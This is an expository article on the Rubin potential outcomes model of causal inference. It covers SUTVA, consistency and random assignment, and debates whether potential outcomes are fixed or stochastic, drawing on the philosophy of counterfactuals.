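# The Rubin causal model: fixed potential outcomes and their stochastic extensions

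## Potential outcomes and causal effects

The Rubin causal model, named after the American statistician Donald Rubin, is a statistical framework for defining and estimating causal effects. Many writers call it the potential outcomes framework, or the Neyman–Rubin model, after Jerzy Neyman, who used the same idea for crop experiments in 1923. Medical researchers, economists and political scientists use it to state exactly what quantity a study is meant to estimate.

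The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between the outcome that person would have with the treatment and the outcome the same person would have without it. If someone takes an aspirin for a headache and the headache is gone an hour later, whether the aspirin caused this depends on how the person's head would have felt at that moment without it. In the standard form of the model, that unseen outcome is one definite value, just like the seen one. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt this and would instead give each person a probability of each outcome. The basic vocabulary stays the same under that change, but only some causal quantities keep their meaning.

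### Units, treatments and outcomes

A unit is what receives the treatment. In *Causality*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Imbens and Rubin (2015) allow a unit to be a person, a firm, a classroom or a market, always at a particular point in time. A woman who has a headache on Monday and another on Tuesday therefore counts as two units. Imbens and Rubin call it "a fundamental mistake" to treat them as one, because by Tuesday she may be less sensitive to aspirin or have a worse headache to begin with.

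A treatment is something the unit could have had or gone without, and its effect is defined only relative to an alternative. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, thought that general discussions of causation paid too little attention to the alternative. He wrote that "A causes B" almost always means that A causes B relative to some other condition, even if that condition is only the absence of A. On his account, a student's schooling can be a cause of a test score because the student could have had different schooling, but the student's race or gender cannot.

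Imbens and Rubin are a little more permissive. They follow Rubin's dictum "no causation without manipulation", so for them the sentence "she has long hair because she is a girl" has no clear causal meaning as it stands, since nobody has described the action that would have made her a boy. But a researcher who changes the ethnicity on a CV has described an action and can sensibly ask about its effect. The claim that a woman got a good job because she went to college falls somewhere in between, because it doesn't specify what she would have done otherwise. She might have joined the military or an artists' colony, and her job would depend on which. Describing the alternative more exactly makes the causal claim clearer.

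Each unit i has two potential outcomes: Y_i(1), the outcome it would have under treatment, and Y_i(0), the outcome it would have under control. Here are both for six invented patients, where an outcome of 1 means recovery and 0 means no recovery.

| Patient | Y_i(1), with treatment | Y_i(0), without treatment | Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cora | 0 | 0 | 0 |
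| Dan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eve | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Finn | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No researcher ever has this table. Suppose that Ada, Ben and Eve get the treatment and the other three do not. The researcher's records then look like this:

| Patient | Received | Y_i(1) | Y_i(0) | Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | treatment | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | treatment | 1 | ? | ? |
| Cora | control | ? | 0 | ? |
| Dan | control | ? | 0 | ? |
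| Eve | treatment | 0 | ? | ? |
| Finn | control | ? | 0 | ? |

Half of the potential outcomes and the entire last column are missing. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that unit. Rubin had already written of "the fundamental problem facing inference for causal effects" in 1978, and he and Imbens quoted the phrase in a 2010 draft of *Causality*.

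Holland stressed the word *observe*, because people often know, or think they know, an outcome they did not see. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on believes it would otherwise have stayed off. That belief rests on assumptions, and it would be much weaker if the light had been flickering for no apparent reason a minute earlier. Holland described two ways around the problem. A laboratory scientist may assume that equipment behaves the same today as it did yesterday, or that two carefully prepared samples are alike in every way that matters, and then fill in the missing value from the other occasion or sample. Neither assumption can be fully tested, though careful work can make it plausible. A statistician instead gives up on finding the effect for a single unit and asks about the average over many.

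### Individual effects, average effects and four kinds of patient

The individual effect, Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), is the last column of the full table. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a stated group of units. For the six patients it is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 + 1) / 6 = 1/3. It also equals the average of Y_i(1) minus the average of Y_i(0). Four of the six patients would recover if all had the treatment and two would if none had it, so the difference is 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. This matters because a researcher can learn about the average of Y_i(1) from some patients and the average of Y_i(0) from others.

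None of the six has an individual effect equal to the average of one third. The average equals every individual effect only if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Holland observed that an education official who must choose one reading program for every first grader in a state wants the average effect, but that someone concerned with a particular unit may find it irrelevant, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

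When the outcome is yes or no, there are just four possible pairs of potential outcomes, which Imbens and Rubin list for aspirin and headaches. In terms of recovery:

| Response type | Y_i(1) | Y_i(0) | Individual effect | Among the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ben |
| Never recovers | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cora |
| Helped | 1 | 0 | 1 | Ada, Dan, Finn |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | −1 | Eve |

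So the average effect on a yes/no outcome is the share of patients helped minus the share harmed, here 3/6 − 1/6. An average effect of zero may mean that the treatment does nothing to anyone, or that it helps and harms in equal numbers. (A similar fourfold sorting, by whether people take the treatment rather than by whether they recover, yields the "compliers" and "defiers" of trials in which some patients ignore their assignment.)

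### Consistency and SUTVA

The step from the full table to the researcher's records relies on the assumption that, once Ada has the treatment, her recorded outcome is the Y_i(1) in her row. This assumption is usually called consistency. If T_i is the treatment that unit i receives, and Y_i without brackets is the observed outcome, consistency is the equation Y_i = Y_i(T_i). It is the only link between the potential outcomes, which define the effect, and the data. Holland pointed out that the model contains three variables (the treatment received and the two potential outcomes) while observation involves only two (the treatment received and the observed outcome), and he thought that discussions of causation often confused the two sets.

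The notation Y_i(1) relies on a further two-part assumption, which Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) in 1980.

One part of the assumption is that no unit's treatment affects another unit. Imbens and Rubin picture two people with headaches in the same room, one of whom complains incessantly unless he gets an aspirin. The other person's headache then depends on both people's tablets, so she has four potential outcomes instead of two, and six pairs to compare. Without this assumption, each patient in a trial of 100 could have a separate potential outcome for each of the 2^100 ways of assigning the drug. Such interference also occurs in practice. A vaccine does little for someone whose neighbors are all immune already. In some early trials of AIDS drugs, many patients shared their tablets with other patients in the hope of avoiding placebos. Agricultural researchers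 have long left unfertilized strips between plots to keep fertilizer from leaching from one to the next. Where interference is unavoidable, researchers can sometimes compare larger units, such as whole schools or communities.

Imbens and Rubin describe an experiment that could check for interference. The experimenter puts people in rooms in pairs, gives aspirin to one member of some pairs and a placebo to one member of the others, and compares the headaches of their companions. This would be informative only if we assume that the pairs do not affect one another, and some assumption of this kind is always needed.

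The other part of SUTVA is that a treatment has no hidden versions. If some of the aspirin tablets are old and weak, then "the outcome with aspirin" is ambiguous for a person who might have got either sort. Tablets may differ from person to person, as long as each person has one well-defined outcome with aspirin. A researcher who suspects hidden versions can list weak and strong aspirin as separate treatments, or use a coarser outcome, such as survival instead of a detailed measure of health. The researcher can also redefine the treatment as a tablet drawn at random from the supply, which introduces chance through the treatment. Imbens and Rubin allow for chance in the outcome itself, remarking in passing that potential outcomes are functions of the unit and the treatment "possibly with stochastic images", though the examples in the chapter all use fixed values.

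### Why random assignment works

Comparing people who had a treatment with people who did not can be badly misleading. In an example from Imbens and Rubin, four patients can each have either a drug or surgery. They would live 1, 6, 1 and 8 more years with the drug, and 7, 5, 5 and 7 with surgery, so surgery is better by two years on average (6 against 4). Suppose a doctor with perfect foresight gives each patient the treatment that is better for them. The surgical patients then live 7 and 5 years and the drug patients 6 and 8, so surgery appears to shorten life by a year on average.

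The doctor's choices depended on the potential outcomes, and a lottery's do not. Take N patients and draw n of them for treatment, every group of n being equally likely. Let T_i be 1 if patient i gets the treatment and 0 if not. The difference between the mean outcomes of the two arms is

D = (1/n) Σ T_i Y_i − (1/(N − n)) Σ (1 − T_i) Y_i

where each sum runs over all N patients. By consistency, Y_i equals Y_i(1) wherever T_i is 1, and Y_i(0) wherever T_i is 0, so

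D = (1/n) Σ T_i Y_i(1) − (1/(N − n)) Σ (1 − T_i) Y_i(0)

Now take the average of D over all the draws that the lottery could have produced. The potential outcomes are the same in every draw. Only T_i varies, and it is 1 in a fraction n/N of the draws. The average of D is therefore

(1/n) Σ (n/N) Y_i(1) − (1/(N − n)) Σ ((N − n)/N) Y_i(0) = (1/N) Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]

which is the average effect. In the language of statistics, the difference between the arms is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. SUTVA came in at the start, when each patient had two potential outcomes and no more. The proof needs no assumption that patients resemble one another, or that the treatment affects them all alike.

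D can be wrong in a single experiment even though it is unbiased. In the records above, two of the three treated patients recovered and none of the controls did, so D is 2/3, twice the true value of 1/3. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six patients for treatment. D is 1/3 in eight of them, 2/3 in six and 0 in six, so its average over all 20 is exactly 1/3.

Without random assignment, the two arms may differ before anyone is treated. Holland showed that if the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the difference between the arms' average outcomes is that effect plus the difference there would have been had neither group been treated. Randomization makes this second difference zero on average.

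### Neyman, Rubin and Holland

Neyman reached the unbiasedness result in a 1923 Polish essay on field trials, which few English-speaking statisticians could read until Dorota Dabrowska and Terry Speed translated it as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed, 1990). He imagined a field of m plots and several crop varieties to compare. Each variety has an urn of m balls, one for each plot, marked with the variety's "potential yield" on that plot. When someone draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others, so only one variety's yield can be observed on each plot. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference some sixty years later. Neyman showed that the expected difference between the average yields drawn from two urns equals the true difference between the varieties' average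 yields over the whole field.

Neyman then asked how far an estimate was likely to stray. The answer depends on r, the correlation between the yields of the two varieties on the same plot, which no field trial can estimate because no plot grows both varieties at once. He advised setting r equal to 1 and accepting that the margin of error might be too wide. The same difficulty arises for other quantities that depend on how a unit's two potential outcomes are related.

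Neyman's urns describe an experiment with a random draw. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, also considered studies without one. He concluded that researchers should randomize whenever possible, but that carefully controlled data from nonrandomized studies are a reasonable and often necessary basis for estimating causal effects. In both kinds of study, researchers observe each unit's potential outcome only under the treatment it received, but the way treatments are assigned differs.

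The name came from Holland, who wrote of "Rubin's model" but acknowledged that Rubin would trace the ideas back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. Holland thought that Rubin's 1974 paper was the first to apply them to the study of causation. He was writing four years before Neyman's 1923 essay appeared in translation. In a comment published with the translation, Rubin called the essay "fundamentally important but previously recondite". *From urn models to box models*, a paper on making Neyman's results accessible, says that most statistics textbooks still seem to leave out potential outcomes.

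### A trial with 100 patients

In a larger invented trial, a lottery assigns 50 of 100 patients to a drug and 50 to a control. Of the treated patients, 30 (60%) recover, and of the controls, 20 (40%) recover, so the estimated average effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In a real trial of this size, the standard error of that estimate would be about 0.1. To set aside this sampling error, suppose that the observed rates hold for all 100 patients, so that 60 would recover if all had the drug and 40 would recover if none had it.

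The average effect is then 0.2, but the response type of any one patient remains open:

| Arm | Result | Patients | Possible response types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | recovered | 30 | always recovers, or helped |
| Treatment | did not recover | 20 | never recovers, or harmed |
| Control | recovered | 20 | always recovers, or harmed |
| Control | did not recover | 30 | never recovers, or helped |

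The four counts don't determine the overall mix of types either. They could arise if the drug would help 20 of the 100 patients and harm nobody, or if it would help 30 and harm 10. In the standard model one mix is nonetheless the true one, because each patient belongs to one definite type, whether or not anybody could ever find out which.

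## What it means for a potential outcome to be fixed, and why the model fixes it

The assumption of fixed potential outcomes is only that each unit i would have exactly one outcome under each treatment t. In the trial of 100 patients, the standard model therefore gives every patient a single value of Y_i(1) and a single value of Y_i(0). The trial has one true mix of response types only because of this assumption. When the outcome is yes or no, the assumption also means that each patient's chance of recovery under a given treatment is either 0 or 1.

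Hernán and Robins (2020) illustrate the assumption in their textbook *Causal Inference* with Zeus, a patient waiting for a heart transplant. If his potential outcomes are fixed, he has a 100% chance of dying with the transplant and a 0% chance without it. If the chances were 90% and 10% instead, his outcomes would be stochastic, and each value recorded for him in a table of potential outcomes would be just one random draw.

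### One value does not require determinism

Critics often take the assumption to be a much bigger claim. The economists de Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, find "a flavor of determinism" in it and repeat the statistician Philip Dawid's word, "fatalism". Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, speak of "Laplacian determinism", the doctrine that the complete state of the world at one moment settles everything that happens afterwards. But there are four different claims here:

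- Y_i(t) has one value.
- Facts that already hold before treatment settle that value.
- Somebody could predict it.
- The world as a whole is deterministic.

The model needs only the claim that Y_i(t) has one value, and this does not imply any of the others. Suppose that Ada will recover after taking the drug only if a certain radioactive atom decays within the hour. On the usual understanding of physics, nothing beforehand settles whether it will. Someone can still maintain that there is a fact about what would happen if she took the drug, because either the atom would decay or it wouldn't. On this view Ada's Y_i(1) is a single value, even though nobody could predict it, earlier facts don't settle it, and the world isn't deterministic. (The view depends on a disputed principle about "would" statements, conditional excluded middle, which Rubin's model presupposes, as Lin argues in *The Logic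 of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (2024).)

In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Sander Beckers (2025) separates two similar assumptions in equation-based causal models. The first is that the values of a variable's causes always determine the variable's value. The second is that the actual world determines a unique alternative world for each intervention. Beckers thinks both are unrealistic and drops both, but someone who believes there is a fact about Ada's atom could drop only the first.

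Conversely, determinism almost guarantees fixed outcomes. If the world is deterministic, its state before treatment and a full description of the treatment together determine what happens to Ada. But "Ada takes the drug" is not a full description, because it doesn't specify the minute she swallows the tablet. If the minute matters, Y_i(1) has no single value, even in a deterministic world, until someone specifies the minute.

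The strongest claim about an individual patient is that the outcomes are predictable, particularly if the prediction has to come from the researcher's records. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) includes a proof that if outcomes were an exact function of the recorded history and the treatments, the data would be free of confounding, even without random assignment. With a single treatment, let X_i be what the records contain about patient i, and suppose that Y_i(t) = g(X_i, t) for some function g. Patients with the same X then have the same Y(1) and the same Y(0), so a doctor choosing among them cannot pick out the ones who would do better on the drug. Fixed outcomes alone do not rule out confounding. The four patients whose doctor had perfect foresight all had fixed survival times, yet comparing drug with surgery made the worse treatment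 look better.

### Where probability enters the standard model

In the standard model, a patient's response to a given treatment is not random. Some of the model's randomness comes from the random assignment of treatments. According to *Design-Based Inference under Random Potential Outcomes* (2025), this is the only source of randomness in the classical framework of Neyman and Rubin. The numbers on the balls in Neyman's urns are fixed, and only the draw is random.

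Researchers may add a second source of randomness by treating the people in a study as a random sample from a larger population. Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus's extended family of 20, 10 of whom would die without a transplant, comes from a very large population in which the true proportion is 57%. The sample proportion is then 50% instead of 57%, even though each person's outcome is fixed.

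This is easy to miss because textbooks drop the subscript, write Y(1), and call it a random variable, which sounds as if a patient's response were random. Cabreros and Storey (2019), in *Causal Models on Probability Spaces*, point out that in probability theory a random variable is, "somewhat counter-intuitively", a deterministic function. It assigns a definite number to each item in a set of possibilities, from which one item is selected at random. If the item is a patient drawn from the 100, Y(1) is a rule that returns 1 for every patient who would recover with the drug and 0 for every patient who wouldn't. Pr[Y(1) = 1] is 0.6 because 60 of the 100 have a 1. Only the choice of patient is random, and Ada's value is fixed. Hernán and Robins therefore note that when i refers to a specific person, Y_i(1) is technically not a random variable, because they are assuming fixed outcomes.

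The mathematics does not require this interpretation, however. If the item drawn were a patient together with the result of a coin toss inside that patient, the same symbol would cover chance in the response. A probability of 0.6 could therefore describe either 60 patients who are certain to recover and 40 who are certain not to, or 100 patients who each have a 0.6 chance of recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the same two explanations for why some smokers never get lung cancer. Smokers may differ, for instance in their genes, or physical determinism may fail. De Paula and Tamer show that when researchers observe each person only once, fixed and stochastic models imply the same average outcomes. In their framework, the fixed model is the special case in which every individual chance is 0 or 1.

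### Why statisticians fix the outcomes

A single trial can't show whether potential outcomes are fixed or stochastic, but nearly everyone treats them as fixed. In *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, VanderWeele and Robins (2012) described the literature on stochastic outcomes as small. There are several reasons for preferring fixed outcomes, some better than others.

If potential outcomes are fixed, a researcher can base the whole statistical argument on the random assignment of treatments. Researchers carry out the assignment themselves and know its probabilities exactly, whereas they would have to guess the probabilities governing a patient's response. In 1923 Neyman objected to the claim in the agricultural literature that probability theory applied to field trials only if the yields of different plots were normally distributed. His urn model made that condition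 unnecessary, since he needed to know only how the plots were drawn. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) quotes Fisher's view that the physical conduct of an experiment "must govern the statistical procedure of its interpretation".

This is a good reason to treat the outcomes as fixed in a calculation, but a poor reason to believe that they are. Treating them as fixed also limits the estimate to the one experiment that was realized. If the same 100 patients could have responded differently on the day, a doctor in another hospital would rather know about the process that produced the responses. *Design-Based Inference under Random Potential Outcomes* lets each outcome depend on a "latent stochastic environment" as well as on the treatment, and defines the effect as an average over possible environments. Under the conditions it sets out, one large experiment is enough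 for valid inference about that average, so researchers can still make good use of randomization without assuming fixed outcomes.

Fixing the outcomes also lets us define an effect on one person. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of epidemiological methods, gives each individual "one and only one response type". In Zeus's family of 20, ten would die with a transplant and ten without, but the transplant would harm six of them and help six others. If each of the 20 instead had a 50% chance of dying whether or not they had a transplant, we could not say that the transplant would harm six of them.

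Being able to define a response type is not evidence that people have one, and some definable types are of no interest. In *Russian roulette*, a paper that uses the game to discuss medical decisions, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and a proposed change that would make it lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Every customer has a fixed response type, but the types don't correspond to any relevant difference between customers, and Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the losses as random. They also describe a treatment that never relieves some patients' migraines but relieves other patients' headaches with some probability. A sensible model might fix the outcomes of the migraine patients and give the others a chance of relief.

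Another reason to fix potential outcomes is the definition of a unit. Imbens and Rubin count a woman on Monday and the same woman on Tuesday as two units, so no unit ever gets the same treatment twice. If she takes aspirin on both days and it works only once, her results are two fixed values belonging to different units, so they aren't evidence that either unit's outcome was random. Neyman reasoned similarly in 1923. He wrote that if we could repeat a trial on the same plot under the same conditions, we could define the plot's true yield as an average over the repetitions. But we can only remeasure the one crop that grew there, so he took the observed yield to be essentially the true one.

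The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees with Imbens and Rubin. In the comments under a 2026 post on his blog, *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, he accepted that people change, so carrying a result from one occasion to the next requires assumptions, but argued that carrying a result from one person to another does too. He accused statisticians, himself included, of a "sleight of hand" in first teaching that only averages can be estimated and then using the average as if it applied to each individual. Brian Knaeble, who was first author on the sensitivity analysis, asked there whether one would rather watch 100 golfers play a hole once each or one golfer play it 100 times. He thought a coach advising that one golfer should prefer to watch the golfer's 100 attempts. Another commenter replied that his own 100 attempts would probably vary about as much as those of 100 different people.

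Gelman has the stronger argument about research practice, since the choice between studying one person often and many people once depends on which assumptions are safer. But his reply doesn't refute fixed outcomes. As De Paula and Tamer explain, if a person makes different choices on different occasions under the same conditions, that counts against a model with one response fixed over time, but not against a model with a separate fixed response for every occasion. The second model can't be refuted because it makes no prediction about the next occasion, so the fact that it can't be refuted is hardly a reason to think it true.

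Finally, a defender of fixed outcomes can attribute any remaining chance to unobserved characteristics, as Judea Pearl's structural causal models do with their background variables. Gelman and Mikhaeil agree that any stochastic model can be rewritten this way. Suppose each of the 100 patients has a 0.6 chance of recovery with the drug and a 0.4 chance without it. We can assign each patient a hidden number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the patient recovers with the drug if the number is below 0.6 and without it if the number is below 0.4. Every patient now has two fixed outcomes, and the chances of recovery are unchanged.

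Unfortunately, there is more than one way to do this. The table gives the expected number of patients of each type when each patient has one hidden number, and when each has two independent numbers, one for each treatment.

| Response type | One hidden number | Two independent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 40 | 24 |
| Never recovers | 40 | 24 |
| Helped | 20 | 36 |
| Harmed | 0 | 16 |

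In both versions, 60% of patients recover with the drug and 40% without it. The rewriting therefore specifies how each patient's two outcomes are related, which the chances do not determine. It is also a stretch to call the hidden number a characteristic of the patient. If Ada's recovery depends on an atom that decays after she swallows the tablet, she did not have that number when she entered the trial.

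### Neyman's "technical errors"

Neyman himself didn't always fix the outcomes completely. In 1935, twelve years after the urns, he and two co-authors, Iwaszkiewicz and Kolodziejczyk, presented a paper on agricultural experiments to the Royal Statistical Society in London. It is mostly remembered for the quarrel it started between Neyman and Fisher. Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, reconstruct its model. A field has N blocks of several plots, and a lottery assigns the treatments to plots within each block. The potential yield of plot j in block i under treatment t is

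x_ij(t) = X_ij(t) + ε_ij(t)

where X_ij(t) is a fixed but unknown "mean yield" and ε_ij(t) is a random "technical error" with an average of zero. The errors are independent of one another and of the lottery, and all have the same variance, σ². So there are two sources of randomness, the lottery and the errors. Each treatment appears once in every block, which makes its average an average of N yields. The errors therefore add σ²/N to the variance of each treatment's average, and 2σ²/N to the variance of the difference between two treatments.

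The effect of one treatment rather than another on a single plot also needs a new definition, because two potential yields with independent errors will almost always differ, even if the treatments are equally good for that plot. Sabbaghi and Rubin therefore use the mean yields X_ij(t), without the errors, to state Fisher's hypothesis that no plot responds differently to different treatments. The stochastic model similarly defines an individual effect as p_i(1) − p_i(0).

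Gelman and Mikhaeil are only partly right to cite the technical errors as an early case of stochastic potential outcomes. Neyman described them as inaccuracies of experimental technique, for example in measuring the crop, and Sabbaghi and Rubin find them "rather obscure". If the error is in the weighing, the plot's real yield may be just as fixed as it was in 1923. If the error is in the sowing, the plot really would have yielded something else, but that is because it got a slightly different treatment. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne raised another objection in 1952, that the model is artificial because it imagines a series of repetitions in which the conditions stay the same and only the errors change.

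### Chance and hidden versions of a treatment

The badly sown plot is an example of a hidden version of a treatment, which is easy to confuse with chance. Hernán and Robins suppose that Zeus would survive his transplant if a surgeon called Asclepios performed it and die if Hygieia did. "Zeus's outcome with a transplant" then has no single value until the surgeon is specified. If Zeus's survival is instead a matter of chance, even specifying the surgeon, the donor, the hour and the instruments doesn't fix his outcome.

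Real treatments often come in versions. In *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, a study of liver transplantation, donated livers differ in quality and can lead to different outcomes, while going without a transplant comes in only one version. If all versions of a treatment lead to the same outcome for a given patient, Y_i(1) is still well defined. For cases where the versions do matter, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, work out when researchers can estimate the overall effect of the treatment and the effect of one version compared with another. They also describe settings in which researchers can ignore the versions without drawing wrong conclusions.

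Unrecorded differences in treatment and pure chance can look identical in the data. If the hospital picks Zeus's surgeon at random and doesn't record the choice, he has a 50% chance of survival, and no hospital statistics would distinguish him from a patient whose body responds at random. But if the hospital discovers that the surgeons' results differ, it can send every patient like Zeus to Asclepios, whereas it has no comparable remedy for pure chance.

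### Whether chance violates SUTVA

Statisticians disagree about whether stochastic outcomes break SUTVA. Under one part of SUTVA, in Rubin's 2005 wording quoted by Gelman and Mikhaeil, treatments have no hidden versions, and "no matter how unit i received treatment 1", the observed outcome would be Y_i(1). Gelman and Mikhaeil point out that Russian roulette has no hidden versions, because the player spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger the same way every time, yet the outcome varies. They conclude that stochastic outcomes require researchers to relax this part of SUTVA. They see nothing wrong with that, since researchers already drop the other part whenever they model one person's treatment affecting another.

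The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman went further in a talk at the 2026 American Causal Inference Conference, where she called SUTVA "mostly not necessary for valid causal estimation and inference most of the time". Gelman's report of the talk lists the second half of SUTVA simply as "deterministic potential outcomes", and he and Spiegelman agree that real outcomes are stochastic. (He was less sure of another of her claims, that adjusting for differences between people before treatment usually doesn't matter. He accepted it for her field but not for social science.)

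Other writers define SUTVA so that chance doesn't violate it. Hernán and Robins include only the absence of interference and of multiple versions of treatment, and treat nondeterministic outcomes separately, as a source of random error. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, an epidemiology paper, takes an intermediate position. It defines SUTVA as each person having only one potential outcome under each exposure, which chance would violate, but it attributes violations to interference and unrecognized versions of the treatment.

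Most of this is a dispute about words. If Y_i(1) has to be a number, chance violates Rubin's sentence. If Y_i(1) can be a probability distribution, which Imbens and Rubin allow in passing, the sentence can hold even when chance affects the outcome, provided the distribution is the same however the unit came to be treated. That condition is a substantive assumption and can fail.

Knaeble and colleagues turn this proviso into a definition of consistency, and their sensitivity analysis is a way to ask how much a conclusion would change if it failed. Let p_i(t) be the chance that person i has the outcome when someone intervenes to set the treatment to t, and let q_i(t) be the chance given that the person comes to have treatment t in the ordinary course of events. For a yes/no outcome, consistency means that q_i(t) = p_i(t) for every person and both treatments. The average effect, which Knaeble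 and colleagues call τ, is the mean of p_i(1) − p_i(0). What ordinary data can tell us about is ψ, the mean of q_i(1) − q_i(0). The bias from inconsistency is the difference between them:

K = ψ − τ, and so τ = ψ − K

In their method, the analyst first calculates the lowest and highest possible ψ, allowing for differences between the people who took the treatment and those who did not. The analyst then subtracts a plausible K from both.

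In their introductory example, Knaeble and colleagues consider whether using a putter for the second shot on a golf hole causes low scores. In invented data, half the golfers putt, and 10% of these get a low score, compared with 1% of those who use an iron. Better golfers are more likely to reach the green and so to putt, which could explain the gap. The researchers assume that differences between golfers account for half of the variation in the choice of club and half of the variation in scores. Under those assumptions, ψ must lie between 0.05 and 0.43, so differences between golfers can't fully explain the gap. But a golfer usually putts because the ball has landed on the green, and putts from different positions are different versions of the treatment, which affect the score. Golfers' anxieties also create different versions, and nobody can record those. K has to allow for such differences.

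In a large randomized trial ψ is known almost exactly, but τ may still differ from it, for instance because patients know which treatment they are getting. Suppose that five percentage points of the 60% recovery rate in the invented trial come from patients' excitement at getting the new drug, and that the control rate is unaffected. Then K is 0.05, and the drug's own average effect is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The analyst can't estimate K from the trial's records, because every treated patient knew about the drug, and so has to choose a value from knowledge of the subject. The same calculation shows how large K would have to be to change the conclusion. In this trial, the drug would have no average effect if K were 0.2.

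## The objection that chance leaves no fact about the untaken treatment

Suppose that Gina, one of the 50 control patients in the invented trial, did not recover, and that the drug would have given her an 80% chance of recovery. The standard model still assigns her a single value of Y_i(1), which is 1 if she would have recovered with the drug and 0 if she would not have. It does the same for each of the other 49 control patients, however much their recoveries would have depended on chance. This relies on a principle philosophers call conditional excluded middle, on which either B would be so if A were so, or B would not be so if A were so.

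Under the ordinary law of excluded middle, it is either true or not true that Gina would have recovered. Conditional excluded middle adds that if it is not true that she would have recovered, then she would have failed to recover. Someone can accept the ordinary law and still think that neither "she would have recovered" nor "she would not have recovered" is true, because she would have had an 80% chance of recovering and there is no further fact about what would have happened.

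Lin pictures the model as a card game. Nature deals everyone a card with "if you take the treatment" on the back and either "cured" or "not cured" on the face, and people can turn the card over only by taking the treatment. Gina never turns hers over, but it still has a result printed on it. The assumption that every card has a result is easy to overlook because it is part of the notation. Anyone who writes that Y_i(1) is either 0 or 1 has already made it. The four response types also depend on it, since a patient with a blank card would not belong to any of them.

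### Lewis's argument

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker built the principle into his theory of conditionals in 1968. David Lewis, whose own theory is in most ways very similar, rejected it in 1973. Lin sets out an influential argument against the principle that goes back to Lewis. Applied to Gina, it runs:

1. If Gina had taken the drug, she would have had an 80% chance of recovering and a 20% chance of not recovering.
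2. So if she had taken it, she might have recovered, and she might not have.
3. If she might not have recovered, it is false that she would have recovered.
4. If she might have recovered, it is false that she would not have recovered.
5. So both statements are false, and conditional excluded middle fails.

Defenders of the principle dispute every step of the argument. A determinist rejects the premise about Gina's 80% chance, holding that the figure only measures our ignorance and that a complete description of Gina and her circumstances would show that she was certain to recover or certain not to. Pearl took roughly this position in *Comment*, a 2000 reply to the statistician Philip Dawid, and held that only quantum phenomena might conflict with it. But a defender of fixed outcomes need not be a determinist, and most of the philosophical dispute is about what follows if Gina's chance is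 real.

The step from a 20% chance of failure to "she might not have recovered" is valid if "might" means only that there would have been some chance. But the argument also needs "might not" to rule out "would", and it is hard to find one meaning of "might" that meets both requirements. Lewis defined "if A, it might be that B" as the denial of "if A, it would be that not B". By that definition, "she might not have recovered" does rule out "she would have recovered", but a 20% chance of failure is no longer enough to establish it. Someone who thinks that she would have recovered despite the chance will say that, in Lewis's sense, it is false that she might not have.

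Lewis's definition also gave him a more direct argument against conditional excluded middle. Suppose that Gina might have recovered. By the definition, it is false that she would not have recovered, so by conditional excluded middle she would have recovered. By the same reasoning, if she might not have recovered, then she would not have recovered. So if both "might" statements are true, she both would and would not have recovered, which is absurd. Lewis concluded that the principle is false, but a defender can reject the definition instead.

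### From "might not" to "not would"

Williams (2008), in *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle*, attacks the definition, and with it the step from "she might not have recovered" to "it is false that she would have". The best evidence for that step is that "she might not have recovered with the drug, but she would have" sounds like a contradiction. Williams points out that "I might not catch the train, but I will catch it" sounds just as bad, yet nobody concludes that "I might not" implies "I won't". If it did, the ordinary remark "I might catch the train and I might not" would be a contradiction. A likelier explanation is that people who flatly assert something present themselves as knowing it, which conflicts with having just admitted that they don't.

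Weaker assertions sound fine, which supports this explanation. In an example of Stalnaker's, someone says that if he had left the house only five minutes before the train, he might have missed it, but he believes he would have made it. A doctor can likewise say that Gina might not have recovered with the drug, but probably would have. If "might not have" contradicted "would have", the doctor's remark would sound as strange as "it is false that she would have recovered, but she probably would have".

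The step also causes trouble with patients who did take the drug. Suppose that Hank, like Gina, had an 80% chance of recovering if he took the drug, and that he took it and recovered. Lewis accepted the rule that if A and B are both true, then it is true that B would be so if A were so. Consistency has the same role in Rubin's model, where Hank's Y_i(1) is 1 because he took the drug and recovered. But Hank also had a 20% chance of not recovering, so by Lewis's argument it is false that he would recover if he took the drug. Lewis could not keep both the rule and the argument for Hank. Another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, dropped the rule. Dropping it in a causal study would cut the link between potential outcomes and data until somebody found a replacement.

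A follower of Lewis can answer that events settled the question for Hank but not for Gina. That distinction is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that a chance of failure is enough to make a "would" claim false.

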